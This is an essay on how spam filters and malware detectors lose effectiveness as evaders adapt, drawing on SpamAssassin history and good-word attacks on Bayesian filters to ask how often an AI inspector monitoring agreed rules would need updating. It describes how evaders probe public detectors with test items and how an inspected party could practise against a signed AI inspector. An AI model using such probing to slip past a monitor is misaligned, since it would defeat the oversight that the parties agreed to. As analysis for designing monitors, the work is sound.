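# Spam filters and antivirus software against evasion: how fast detectors age and how often an AI inspector would need updating

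## How detectors work and why they age

Spam filters and antivirus products are detectors, meaning programs that label an item, such as a message or a file, as forbidden or allowed. Evaders are people or groups who change their messages or programs so that a detector allows them. In *Email Spam Filtering*, a research review, Cormack (2008) writes that countermeasures are as old as spam itself. The first were ad hoc interventions by administrators, followed by hand-written rules and then machine learning, and spammers altered their messages to defeat each of them. A detector that works well today will usually work less well later, and there are measurements for spam and malware of how much and how quickly performance declines.

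Those measurements may help with AI inspectors, a newer kind of detector with almost no record of its own. An AI inspector is an AI system that examines the activities of consenting parties and reports only breaches of rules they have agreed on. The parties might be two companies, an AI laboratory and its customer, or two states with a treaty. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argue that a capable model could serve as the trusted third party where cryptographic methods are impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists a mutually trusted AI system as one way to check complex claims without exposing everything else, if the technology develops favourably. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches* describes two organisations jointly hiring an AI auditor, which reviews one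 side's data, reports on the agreed questions and then deletes the data.

*Auditor in a box* (2026) describes an AI inspector, with a working prototype, in which an open model runs inside a sealed region of a processor. Both parties sign the exact program, prompts and choice of model, so the inspected party can run an identical copy on its own computers and practise against it for as long as it likes. Replacing the model requires a new plan and new signatures, so the parties cannot simply update it every night. Users of such a system would therefore want to know how long a detector stays effective once the other side knows it.

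### Three ways to detect

The oldest method checks each item for a signature, a stored pattern such as a sequence of bytes or a phrase that identifies known bad items. This was easy with early spam because subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!" hardly varied, and a filter could discard every message that carried one (Fawcett, 2004, *"In vivo" spam filtering*). Signatures take little compute and are easy to explain, but they fail as soon as the string changes.

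A learned detector instead starts from examples that people have labelled good or bad, and works out which features go with which label. *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (Chow, Kan and colleagues, 2023) analysed a set of Android apps in which an instruction that starts a background service appears in 23% of the malware and 6% of the harmless apps. Finding that instruction in an unknown app multiplies the odds that the app is malware by almost four. This is weak evidence, since plenty of harmless apps run background services, but a learned detector adds up many such hints to produce a score.

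The remaining method is to watch behaviour. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for their return. A monitor can halt any program that rapidly overwrites hundreds of documents with encrypted data, even without a stored copy of the program's code. However, the program must be running before the monitor can detect it, and a legitimate encryption tool may trigger a false alarm. Email filters can similarly use records of who normally writes to whom.

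Most products mix these methods. An AI inspector built on a language model would be a learned detector, but its instructions would look more like a published rule, because they are prose that both parties have read.

### Errors, thresholds and base rates

Cormack's review judges filters by their false positive rate, which is the share of allowed items they wrongly flag, and their false negative rate, which is the share of forbidden items they wrongly pass. Many filters compute a score for each message and flag everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more spam, but it also flags more legitimate messages that score in the same range, such as a real mortgage offer. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the designer needs a better score to reduce both.

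Suppose a filter with a high threshold checks a million messages, half of them spam, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 2%. A lower threshold would change those rates to 0.5% and 1%. In the last row of the table, the threshold is high but only one item in a thousand is forbidden.

| Setting, per million items | Forbidden items missed | Allowed items wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
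|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold, half forbidden | 10,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| Low threshold, half forbidden | 5,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |
| High threshold, one in 1,000 forbidden | 20 | 999 | 49.5% |

Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each error does. Fawcett, writing at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, criticizes researchers for treating spam filtering as a static text classification problem. On a live mail account, some errors are worse than others, the proportion of spam changes, and spammers adapt. A missed spam message is a slight irritation, but losing a legitimate message may be a disaster. Fawcett reports the view of a filtering company's chief technology officer that losing even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because users then have to read through the spam folder. Fawcett assumed that a false positive is ten times as harmful as a false negative.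 On that assumption, when half the mail is spam, the high threshold in the table does 15,000 units of harm and the low threshold does 30,000.

However, the proportion of spam changes over time. Fawcett combined one archive's spam from 2002 with his own saved mail and found that spam's weekly share ranged from about 67% to 99%. In another person's mailbox, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within one month. With the error rates and costs above, the low threshold becomes the better choice once spam exceeds 80% of the mail. The best threshold for that second mailbox would therefore have changed during the month, even if every spam message had looked the same.

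The table's last row is probably closer to an AI inspector's situation, since parties that sign an agreement presumably breach it rarely. About half of the flags would then be wrong, even with error rates that would be excellent for an email filter. *Auditor in a box* proposes an appeals process in which a wrongly flagged party supplies evidence that clears it, and the system checks that evidence under rules both sides have signed. Designers can then use a more sensitive classifier. That seems right as long as appeals take little effort to resolve, which might not be true of a thousand appeals for every thousand real breaches.

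### Three causes of decay

Decay is the fall in a detector's performance over time when nobody updates it. Some decay comes from changes unrelated to the detector, as when spammers take up new products and frauds for commercial reasons and their vocabulary changes as a result. Fawcett tested which words in the 2002 archive appeared in a given week more often than chance would explain. "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" surged together in week 18, during a wave of bank-transfer frauds, and "christmas" surged late in the year. In April 2003 a flood of messages advertised playing cards that showed Iraq's most wanted men. The campaign soon died down, and few of its distinctive terms remained useful for prediction. A filter trained before such a campaign is unlikely to give its words much weight, and training one during the campaign teaches it words that will soon be useless.

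Harmless items change too. *DRMD* (2025) and *SEED* (2026), both on malware detection, point out that developers of harmless apps keep adding features. If more of these apps start using background services, more of them will resemble older malware, and false positives may rise even if the malware doesn't change.

Evaders also respond to the detector itself. Once filters scanned message text for "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra", put invisible HTML comments in the middle of words, or padded their messages with ordinary English to confuse filters that counted words. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give three marks of this kind of change: it affects only the malicious items, its direction depends on the detector in use, and its purpose is to make that detector fail. The designer therefore has some influence over how evaders will change,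 but none over changes caused by a new product or a Christmas sale.

Security researchers usually call all of this concept drift. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) explains that the term strictly means only a change in P(y | x), the probability that an item with features x belongs to class y, such as "malware". A change in the mix of features, or in the proportion of bad items, is a different kind of shift. Even the strict terms don't distinguish deliberate changes from accidental ones, because they describe only the statistics. A new malware family that happens to resemble harmless apps can produce the same change in P(y | x) as one that its makers disguised on purpose.

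For that reason, data on decay rarely show its cause. A typical decay curve gives one number per month, which doesn't show whether attackers changed their spam or malware to evade the detector or for some other reason. That number is often the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are bad) and recall (the share of bad items that the detector flags).

Chow and colleagues examined why one such curve declined. They trained a base classifier on the first six months of a collection of Android apps from 2014 to 2018. For each later month, they trained two more classifiers, adding half of that month's apps to the original training data. One received both the malware and the harmless apps from that half, and the other received only the malware. They tested all three on the other half. Adding the harmless apps made little difference, so changes in harmless apps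 explained little of the decline. Most of it came from two malware families, Dnotua and Airpush. Dnotua was absent from the first six months, and adding samples of it to the training data raised later detection considerably. Airpush was present from the start but changed over time. A classifier trained only on early Airpush samples recognised 51% of the later ones, compared with 100% in the same test on another family, Revmob.

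This analysis separates new families from evolving ones and from changes in harmless apps, but it does not show whether Airpush's makers altered their code because detectors were catching it. It also covered only the five largest of 177 families and needed correct family labels for every month, which the operator of a live detector does not have. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drift may come from how crudely the features represent an app. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also describe the main causes of drift in malware detection as not yet well understood.

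The choice of test data also makes decay harder to measure. In *Better Call Graphs* (2025), accuracy falls as the gap between training and test data grows, but harmless apps make up 84.9% of the earlier test set and 32.7% of the later one. A shift like that can change precision, and so the F1 score, even when both error rates stay the same. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found very different results over the same period on two standard Android datasets, although both followed the accepted rules for time-ordered tests. A single decay curve is therefore weak evidence of how detectors age in general, and even weaker evidence of how much of the decay came from evasion.

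### The update loop and the evader's loop

Detectors recover from a miss through an update loop, in which someone notices and labels the miss, and developers build, test and release a fix. Response time is the time from the first use of a successful evasion until an updated detector is running everywhere. The update interval, the time between two releases, is only part of that, so daily releases do little good against an evasion that takes a month to notice.

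A detector's mistakes are easiest to notice when users see them. Someone who finds spam in an inbox can report it, but people seldom open the quarantine folder, as Cormack notes, so wrongly flagged messages can go unseen. The victim of a program that secretly copies passwords may notice nothing. Operators can monitor for drift automatically, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) reports that abrupt changes are the easiest to catch, while gradual ones take more sophisticated methods. According to Sethi and Kantardzic, monitors that track accuracy need fresh labels, and monitors that react to any change in the data raise many false alarms. An evader may also shape the change so that the monitor misses it.

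Labelling is often the bottleneck. *DRMD* cites an estimate that Google's app store receives up to 10,000 new apps a day, while an average company can review about 80 a day by hand. According to *Trident* (2026), retraining on expert labels works but is slow and expensive. People also make mistakes. Cormack reports that one careful reader judged the same 1,900 messages twice and disagreed with himself on three, and that Hotmail users in one study mislabelled 3% of their own mail.

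The fix may be as small as one new signature. At worst, developers must find new features before retraining can help. Sethi and Kantardzic describe this happening when attacks imitate allowed items so closely that the existing features no longer separate the two classes. Developers must test any fix on allowed items before release, because a hasty rule can block legitimate mail or files.

From 2005 to 2007 the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of public trials of search and filtering software, tested spam filters on 721,461 messages. In the main task, each filter received the correct label, spam or not spam, right after every decision. Filters generally did worse when the labels came late, and Cormack calls the drop remarkable when they received labels for only some recipients' mail.

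The evader's loop is shorter. Evaders try a changed item on the detector, keep the changes that pass, use them in bulk, and start again when they stop working. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated this loop with a program that starts from one seed sample, searches outward from it by submitting new samples to the detector, keeps those the detector labels legitimate, and blends and perturbs these to make many more. The program needs only the detector's verdicts, so test access (the ability to see verdicts on trial items before using them) is enough. Spammers can get a little of this from any mail server, since they learn something about the filter when the server does not reject a message. Evaders know which of their items are bad, so they have nothing to label. They also have no false positives to worry about and no customers to send updates to. They can tolerate a high failure rate too, since by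 Cormack's account spam can be profitable even if only one recipient in ten thousand responds.

Evaders and designers adapt to each other. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes an example involving spam that hid its text in images. Spammers added random noise to the images to get past existing defences, and designers then trained classifiers on low-level visual features. Other researchers have modelled the contest as a formal game. Designers can also simulate attacks before release and fix the weaknesses they find. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) recommends this because it should force evaders to spend more time and skill on each new evasion, but acknowledges that it cannot cover an opponent's unknown or changing methods.

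Fawcett suggested three other responses to an adaptive opponent: conceal the technique, build deception into it, or shorten the deployment cycle. An AI inspector would have trouble with all of them. Its users sign the program in advance, which rules out most secrets, and under *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) any change to the scope of monitoring needs new signatures from both sides. *Auditor in a box* proposes two ways to restore some concealment. The system would pick one of several agreed models at random for each run, and each party could add a filter, hidden from the other party, against manipulated inputs. No counterparty that really wants to break the prototype has tried yet.

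## SpamAssassin: public rules against twelve years of spam

SpamAssassin is a free, open-source filter that runs on mail servers. Anyone can read its rules, so spammers are in a similar position to a party that has already seen an AI inspector's rules. The project also keeps its old releases online, so researchers can run a filter from 2002 on spam from 2010 and measure how well it does.

### How a message gets its score

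Apache SpamAssassin's *Welcome to SpamAssassin* describes a filter that combines text and header analysis, Bayesian filtering (which learns from labelled mail how often each word appears in spam), blocklists, and shared databases of known spam. The text and header analysis uses hundreds of rules, most of them regular expressions (patterns that can each match many related strings). *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a rule that matches "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra" in capitals or lower case. Each rule has a score, and the filter marks a message as spam if the scores of the matching rules add up to more than a threshold, usually 5.0.

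Suppose a message arrives with the subject line "CHEAP VIAGGRA TODAY", a malformed message ID (the serial number that mail software gives each message) and instructions for leaving the mailing list. With scores made up for this example, the misspelling adds 2.4 points, the capitals 1.3, the message ID 1.0 and the instructions 0.6. The total is 5.3, so the filter marks the message as spam. If the spammer writes the subject in lower case, the total falls to 4.0 and the message gets through, although it still matches three rules. A spammer only has to avoid enough rules to get below the threshold, and can work out which ones in advance because the scores are public too.

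A program sets most of the scores. The project first runs its rules over large collections of mail, a process Apache SpamAssassin calls a mass-check, and the program then searches for the scores that best separate spam from legitimate messages. A badly written rule can end up with a high score if it matched some spam and no legitimate mail in those collections.

### Six releases and 2.2 million messages

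Guerra and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases on 2,223,353 messages from the Spam Archive, which then covered March 1998 to February 2010. They switched off every rule that depended on blocklists or other outside information, because past versions of those lists were not always available. The remaining rules, which covered each message's content and headers, changed a great deal between releases.

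| Release | Date | Rules | New rules | Rules dropped from the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | October 2002 | 655 | – | – |
| 2.6.4 | July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 (53%) |
| 3.0.0 | June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 (53%) |
| 3.1.0 | June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 (26%) |
| 3.2.0 | January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 (46%) |
| 3.3.0 | June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 (40%) |

Guerra and colleagues reasonably infer from the dropped rules that some had stopped working, although developers also remove rules that duplicate others or match legitimate mail. Turnover slowed over the period. The 2003 release dropped more than half of the previous release's rules after nine months, while the 2009 release dropped 40% after twenty-nine months.

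To see how rules aged, the researchers took the rules that were new in each release and counted how many of them matched an average message from each year. The count peaked around the release year and then fell for every release except 3.3.0, which was probably too recent to show a decline. The count fell more slowly for the 2002 release than for the others.

Guerra and colleagues also identified the best match for each message, the release with the most matching rules. Release 3.2.0 was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007, the year it came out. The other releases, apart from the oldest, also did best on spam from the year before their own. In 2010 the newest release was the best match for 60% of the spam, leaving about 40% for releases three to seven years old. The published figures for the individual releases add up to more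 than 100%, so the split among the older ones is uncertain. Guerra and colleagues conclude that several "generations" of spam circulate at once, because some spammers adopt new techniques early and others keep using old bulk-mail software.

A release can stop being the best match without catching any less spam, if a newer release matches more rules. To measure catches, the researchers separately recorded whether each release's total score for a message passed 5.0, then grouped messages that the six releases treated alike. The last row of the table below averages the groups' catch rates, weighted by group size, to give a rate for the whole archive.

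| Group of messages | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most releases catch them | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Only the 2007 and 2009 releases catch most | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Only the 2009 release catches most | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| All releases miss most | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
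| Whole archive | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

By 2010 the first group made up about 20% of spam and the second almost 50%. If the catch rates in the table held for that year, the content rules in the 2007 release alone would have caught at least 70% of spam, and those in the 2005 release a little under 30%. So a filter three years out of date would have done fairly well, and one five years out of date badly. The gap comes almost entirely from one kind of spam that became common around 2004 and that the 2005 release mostly missed from the start.

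New releases also missed some spam that earlier ones had caught. The 2007 release caught a third of the last group, and the 2009 release caught none of it. Most of those messages date from before 2002, and Guerra and colleagues suggest that developers let the rules for them lapse once they became rare. The group grew slightly in the archive's last years. They therefore recommend combining old and new filters, since a filter that follows only the latest spam may miss old spam when it returns.

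### Other explanations for the drop in 2007

A change in the archive at the same time may help explain the fall from 65% to 30%, which Guerra and colleagues read as a quick reaction by spammers to a new release. The archive's messages come from spam traps, which are addresses that exist only to attract spam. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) reports that Bruce Guenter, who runs the archive, attributed a spike in volume during 2006 to one trap with a wildcard address. That trap took in more and more spam, most of it duplicates, and Guenter disabled it after 2006.

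That would have changed the mix of spam between 2006 and 2007 even if spammers had changed nothing. Guerra and colleagues found that release 3.3.0 would have been the best match for spam from the few years before it came out, except 2006. They suggest that spammers quickly abandoned some peculiar tactics from that year, but the trap seems at least as good an explanation.

There is also a selection effect, because developers write rules for techniques that are common at the time. Many of those techniques would later become less common for commercial reasons or by chance, so matches would peak around each release even if spammers never reacted to the rules. To separate this effect from spammers' reactions, a researcher would need to compare similar techniques that SpamAssassin did not target, and the study has no such comparison.

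The archive contains no legitimate mail either, so the study cannot compare false positives. A release could have matched more spam partly because its rules were broader. The results also leave out the blocklists and learned filtering that a working installation would use, so the catch rates in the table probably understate how much spam each release could catch.

### Techniques that died out and techniques that lasted

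Calton Pu and Steve Webb of Georgia Tech had already studied the same question one technique at a time. In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006), they used SpamAssassin's tests to measure how common each technique was from month to month. They used "extinction" for techniques that fell to zero or nearly zero during the study, and "co-existence" for those that kept a steady share of spam through the end, even though filters could detect them. A third category, "complex", covered techniques that mixed these patterns or varied widely.

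Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study at Rhodes University in South Africa on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007. Pu and Webb had not published their method for sorting techniques, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. For a test s, let f(s, n) be the share of month n's spam that matches it. They added up the changes from each month to the next,

c(s) = Σ |f(s, n) − f(s, n+1)|,

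and classed the test as complex if the sum reached a fixed bound. Each remaining test earned points for every month in which it matched something and lost 10 for every month in which it matched nothing. They divided each month's points by k², where k is 1 for the final month, 2 for the month before, and so on. A total above zero meant co-existence and anything else meant extinction. A test with no matches in the final month lost 1,000 points, so it always counted as extinct.

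These definitions are looser than their names suggest. A test that matched one message in each of the last two months, and none before, would count as co-existing. A test that matched only one message, in 2003, would count as extinct, although the spam technique it detects was never common.

Pu and Webb classed 48% of tests as extinct, 13% as co-existing and 39% as complex. Irwin and Friedman's replication found 51%, 31% and 18%. The close agreement on extinction may be partly luck, because the replication had less than a tenth as many messages per month and used a later version of SpamAssassin that kept only 383 of the earlier version's 795 tests. Irwin and Friedman describe the comparison as severely limited.

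Guerra and colleagues compared how common each technique was before and after the SpamAssassin release that first detected it. Malformed Outlook message IDs fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines in capitals from 13% to 1%. Other techniques became more common, such as illegal characters in the subject line, which rose from 1% to 5%.

The ten clearest extinctions all involve wording or formatting that a spammer can change in the message. Of the ten clearest survivors, five involve how the sending computer identifies itself to the mail server. Much spam came from hijacked home computers, and disguising those may be harder than rewriting a subject line. This is only a guess from twenty examples, but it would explain why some public rules lasted much longer than others.

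SpamAssassin's rules against HTML tricks for disguising words also came too late to have started the decline of those tricks. Guerra and colleagues found that the rules first appeared in release 3.0.0, in 2004, but the decline had begun at the end of 2003. They took their finding as support for Pu and Webb, who attributed the decline to successful filtering. Other filters might still have started it.

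Terry Sullivan presented a more reassuring result at a spam conference at MIT in January 2004. Thomas Juntunen, who supplied the data, summed it up on a developers' mailing list as spam changing much more slowly than people thought (Juntunen, 2004). Juntunen had saved all his spam since late 2000 and run about 12,000 messages through SpamAssassin. Sullivan took the record of which rules each message triggered and applied principal component analysis, which compresses many measurements into a few composite ones. According to Guerra and colleagues, he analysed 2,500 messages, and two composites kept 86% of the information. One, with 70%, stayed constant over time, and the other, with 16%, changed.

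However, as Juntunen explained in a later message, Sullivan looked at the triggered rules, not the text. He would have missed any new trick that no rule described, so the method probably makes spam look more stable than it was. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, studied the filter and spam together and found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness had hardly changed over two years while both evolved. Spam may have changed slowly, or it may have changed fast and the developers kept up.

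### Whether publishing a rule shortens its life

In *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule*, Justin Mason, one of SpamAssassin's developers, recounts a 2005 debate among the developers about how long a rule could last once it was public. He tested this on a single rule, which matched an unusual format for the line of characters separating the parts of a message. The rule matched 17.5% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail.

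The rule entered the project's public code in May 2004 and came out in release 3.0.0 that September (Guerra and colleagues date the release to June). If spammers were reading the code, matches should have dropped after May, and if they were reacting to releases, after September. Mason plotted matches in two-hour windows from January 2004 to May 2005. The rule stayed about as effective during the four months before the release, declined a little afterward, and was still matching a good portion of spam eight months later. But Mason picked it to show that very successful rules can last, so it is weak evidence about the typical rule.

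Loren Wilton, a contributor, had seen the opposite with rules posted on the users' mailing list. On Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* page, Wilton wrote that a posted rule usually lost about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours and was nearly useless within a week, though some recovered months later. Discussing a rule without posting its text did no harm, nor did leaving it on a website for anyone to download. Wilton found this strange and gave no data. Spammers may see exactly what to change when a rule is posted on its own, but overlook the same rule among five hundred others. People may also post rules against campaigns that are about to end anyway.

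Mason guessed that most spammers were slow to adapt because many used pirated bulk-mail programs and could not get updates, and perhaps because SpamAssassin was a minor target compared with AOL, then a large email provider with many more potential victims. Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?* adds that most spammers no longer wrote their own software, so a rule against a quirk of that software kept working until its makers fixed the quirk and their customers upgraded, which could take several months. Some spam text also stayed the same, and a rule for the phrase "My Wife, Jody", from a 1990s chain letter, was still matching new spam years later.

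AOL kept its filter secret, but spammers still got around it. Some filters compute a fingerprint of each message and block any fingerprint that turns up too often, so spammers began adding random text to make every copy unique. Mason (2004), in *Spam*, reported finding the manual for a bulk-mail program, which gave AOL's private system as the reason for the random text and did not mention the public fingerprint systems. SpamAssassin's developers used those public systems and had assumed they were the target. Spammers did not need to see AOL's rules, because they could open an AOL account, send themselves test messages and keep adjusting until one arrived.

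A public filter makes such testing even easier, and some spammers later took advantage. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues (2011) studied the business of botnets, the networks of hijacked computers that sent most spam. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported that each control server in one of these botnets, Cutwail, had a copy of SpamAssassin. Customers could run a message through the filter and rework it until it passed. The slow decline of Mason's rule is a poor guide to spammers like these.

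The same is probably true of an AI inspector. Many spammers could ignore SpamAssassin because they could reach plenty of other inboxes. But a company or state that wanted to break an agreement would have to evade one detector, and would have a strong reason to study it.

### The date rule of 2010

SpamAssassin's best-known rule failure was caused by a date bug, not evasion by spammers. Release 3.2.0 contained a rule meant to catch messages with dates far in the future. Romero (2010) posted the rule's pattern, 20[1-9][0-9], to a security mailing list. It matches every year from 2010 to 2099. In 2007 a message dated 2010 was suspicious, and the scoring program gave the rule up to 3.55 points, depending on which other parts of the filter were on. On 1 January 2010 the rule began to match almost all mail.

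According to *SAY2K10 Doh* (Mason, 2010), this in effect lowered the threshold from 5.0 points to 1.5. A newsletter that had scored 1.6 now scored 5.1 and went to the spam folder. Most legitimate mail still scored low enough to get through, but the false positive rate was 2% during the first 13 hours of the year.

A user had spotted the problem more than a year before. Grepular's *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* dates the first report to November 2008 and the correction to June 2009. The correction was a one-character change that postponed the problem to 2020, but Mason made it only in the development version. He forgot to copy it to the stable version that people were using, and nobody else noticed.

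The project reacted within about a day of legitimate mail starting to disappear, releasing a corrected rule at around 19:00 UTC on 1 January. In the official notice, *NOTICE*, O'Shea (2010) apologised and told users of versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.5 to run the update program or set the rule's score to zero. The corrected rule helped only the servers that fetched updates. Three days later, Romero was still warning other administrators and said the update program did not always work for him.

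Mason pointed out that the rule was unnecessary because a better-written rule already caught messages with future dates. He wanted more developers to check each other's work, and a scoring program that would not give so many points to a simple rule unless a person had vetted it.

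## Learned spam filters and the first theory of evasion

SpamAssassin's developers had to think of a rule for each new trick. In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) describes spending about six months on such rules and finding the last few percent of spam very hard to catch without also blocking legitimate mail. He then switched to a naive Bayes filter, which learns from labelled mail how strongly each word indicates spam. Researchers had applied the method to spam by 1998, but Graham's essay made it popular. Because the filter computes its score with simple arithmetic, researchers soon worked out how many ordinary words a spammer would have to add to get a message through, and then how the filter's designer could respond.

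### How the filter combines words

Graham counted every word in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. If a word appears b times in B spam messages and g times in G legitimate messages, its spam probability is

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G).

Graham doubled each word's count in legitimate mail to reduce false positives, so a word that appears 100 times in the spam and 5 times in the legitimate mail gets a spam probability of 100/110, or about 0.91. He also kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave 0.4 to words new to the filter.

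To score a message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. It turns each probability into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together and converts the result back into a probability. A message that scores above 0.9 counts as spam. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence, even though words like "valuable" and "promotion" tend to appear together.

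The table below uses probabilities that Graham published from his own mail. The first four words form a short, invented spam message, and the spammer then adds the last three.

| Word | Spam probability | Effect on the odds | Odds so far | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| promotion | 0.99 | × 99 | 99 | 0.99 |
| enter | 0.91 | × 9.8 | 970 | 0.999 |
| investment | 0.86 | × 6.0 | 5,800 | 0.9998 |
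| valuable | 0.82 | × 4.7 | 27,000 | 0.99996 |
| quite | 0.03 | ÷ 32 | 860 | 0.999 |
| various | 0.06 | ÷ 15 | 56 | 0.98 |
| difficult | 0.07 | ÷ 13 | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Three ordinary words are enough to get this message through, but real spam was usually harder to disguise. One of Graham's examples contained more than fifteen words with a spam probability of 0.99, which would fill the filter's list of fifteen and leave no room for "quite". The spammer would also have to know which words the filter treats as innocent, and these differ from person to person. One spam message got past Graham's filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and the name of his friend Morris. Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives, but he tested it only on his own mail.

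Graham also expected the filter to learn spammers' new tricks by itself. If spammers misspell a word to hide it, the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the word was, because hardly anyone else writes it that way.

### Experiments with added words

Companies selling spam filters disagreed about whether adding words to spam helped it evade Bayesian filters in practice. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that those selling other kinds of filter said it did, while those selling Bayesian filters said it didn't.

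Graham-Cumming had run his own test in 2004 on POPFile, a naive Bayes filter. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the copies got through. He then gave the spammer feedback by putting a remote image in each copy, which loaded from the spammer's server if the message arrived and the user opened it. A second filter learned from these signals which added words were getting through. After 10,000 messages to a single user, it had found a small set of words that worked, including "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. If so, the list would have been little use against anyone else. Mail programs can cut off the feedback by not loading remote images.

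Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), took one short advertisement for spyware removal and made 1,000 padded copies at each of seven lengths, from 10 to 400 added words. They ran the copies through two filters. CRM114, which looks at sequences of words, caught every one. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", let through none of the copies with 100 random dictionary words, but 943 of the 1,000 with 100 common English words. Training it on the original advertisement reduced that to 735, but it still let through every copy with 200 common words. However, the experiment used only one advertisement, and Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that the messages had very little header information, which most filters use heavily.

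Lowd and Meek worked on a much larger scale in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), training two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up a weight for each word but sets the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both filters wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that Lowd and Meek attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. The table shows how many added words it took to get half the blocked spam through.

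| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | makes things worse | makes things worse | 0 |
| Common English words, best list | 898 | 845 | 0 |
| Common in ordinary text but rare in spam, best list | 112 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
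| Best good words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Adding random words backfired because so much spam already contained them that they had become slight evidence of spam. To find good words by testing, the spammer starts with one blocked message and one allowed message, and changes one into the other a word at a time until the verdict flips. This produces a message that the filter only just blocks. Adding almost any good word will get that message through, so the spammer can test dictionary words by adding them one at a time. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for reaching 10 million inboxes, but think even 10,000 might be too many for reaching 1,000.

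The maximum entropy filter did better on ordinary mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages. But it was easier to beat by testing, because it gave a few words very large weights. A detector's accuracy on ordinary items is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do against someone who can test it.

Lowd and Meek then measured how well retraining restored detection. They took 5,000 messages, padded the spam among them with just enough good words to get it past the filters, and added the result to the training data with extra weight. They tested the retrained filters on another 5,000 messages. Before retraining, padding had cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% or 87%, depending on the word list, and the amount that maximum entropy blocked by more than 99%. After retraining, the largest loss was 0.15%.

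The filters recovered almost fully, but the conditions were favourable. They got a correct label for every padded message, and Lowd and Meek picked the extra weight that gave the best results on test data. The spammer also kept using the same word lists and did not search for new words against the retrained filters. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than such a search. Retraining is also risky, since Nelson found that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make a filter unusable.

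### The spammer's costs and the filter's reply

Retraining begins only after some spam has got through. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to build a filter that anticipates the spammer's changes. They treated filtering as a game in which each side has its own gains and losses.

The filter gains 1 point for each correct label and loses 1 for each spam message it misses. It loses 10 points for each legitimate message it flags as spam, or 100 or 1,000 in other versions of the game. With a penalty of 10, flagging a message gives a higher expected score than letting it through only if the odds that it is spam are above 5.5 to 1.

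The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through, but has to pay for every change. Dalvi and colleagues write this cost as Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′), the price of changing feature i of a message from xᵢ to xᵢ′. In the simplest version, each added word costs 1 point. The cost reflects the fact that a heavily altered message sells less. The spammer looks for the cheapest disguise that works:

minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) subject to Σ ΔLOᵢ ≥ gap(x).

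Here ΔLOᵢ is how much a change lowers the logarithm of the odds, and gap(x) is how far the original message is above the threshold. The four-word message in the first table has odds of about 27,000 to 1, so the spammer must divide them by about 4,900 to get below 5.5. Adding "quite" and "various" divides them by only about 490, but also adding "difficult" is enough. If those are the best words available, the spammer loses 3 points by using the disguise and gains 20, so the spammer uses it. If every disguise lost the spammer more than 20 points, the spammer would send the message unchanged.

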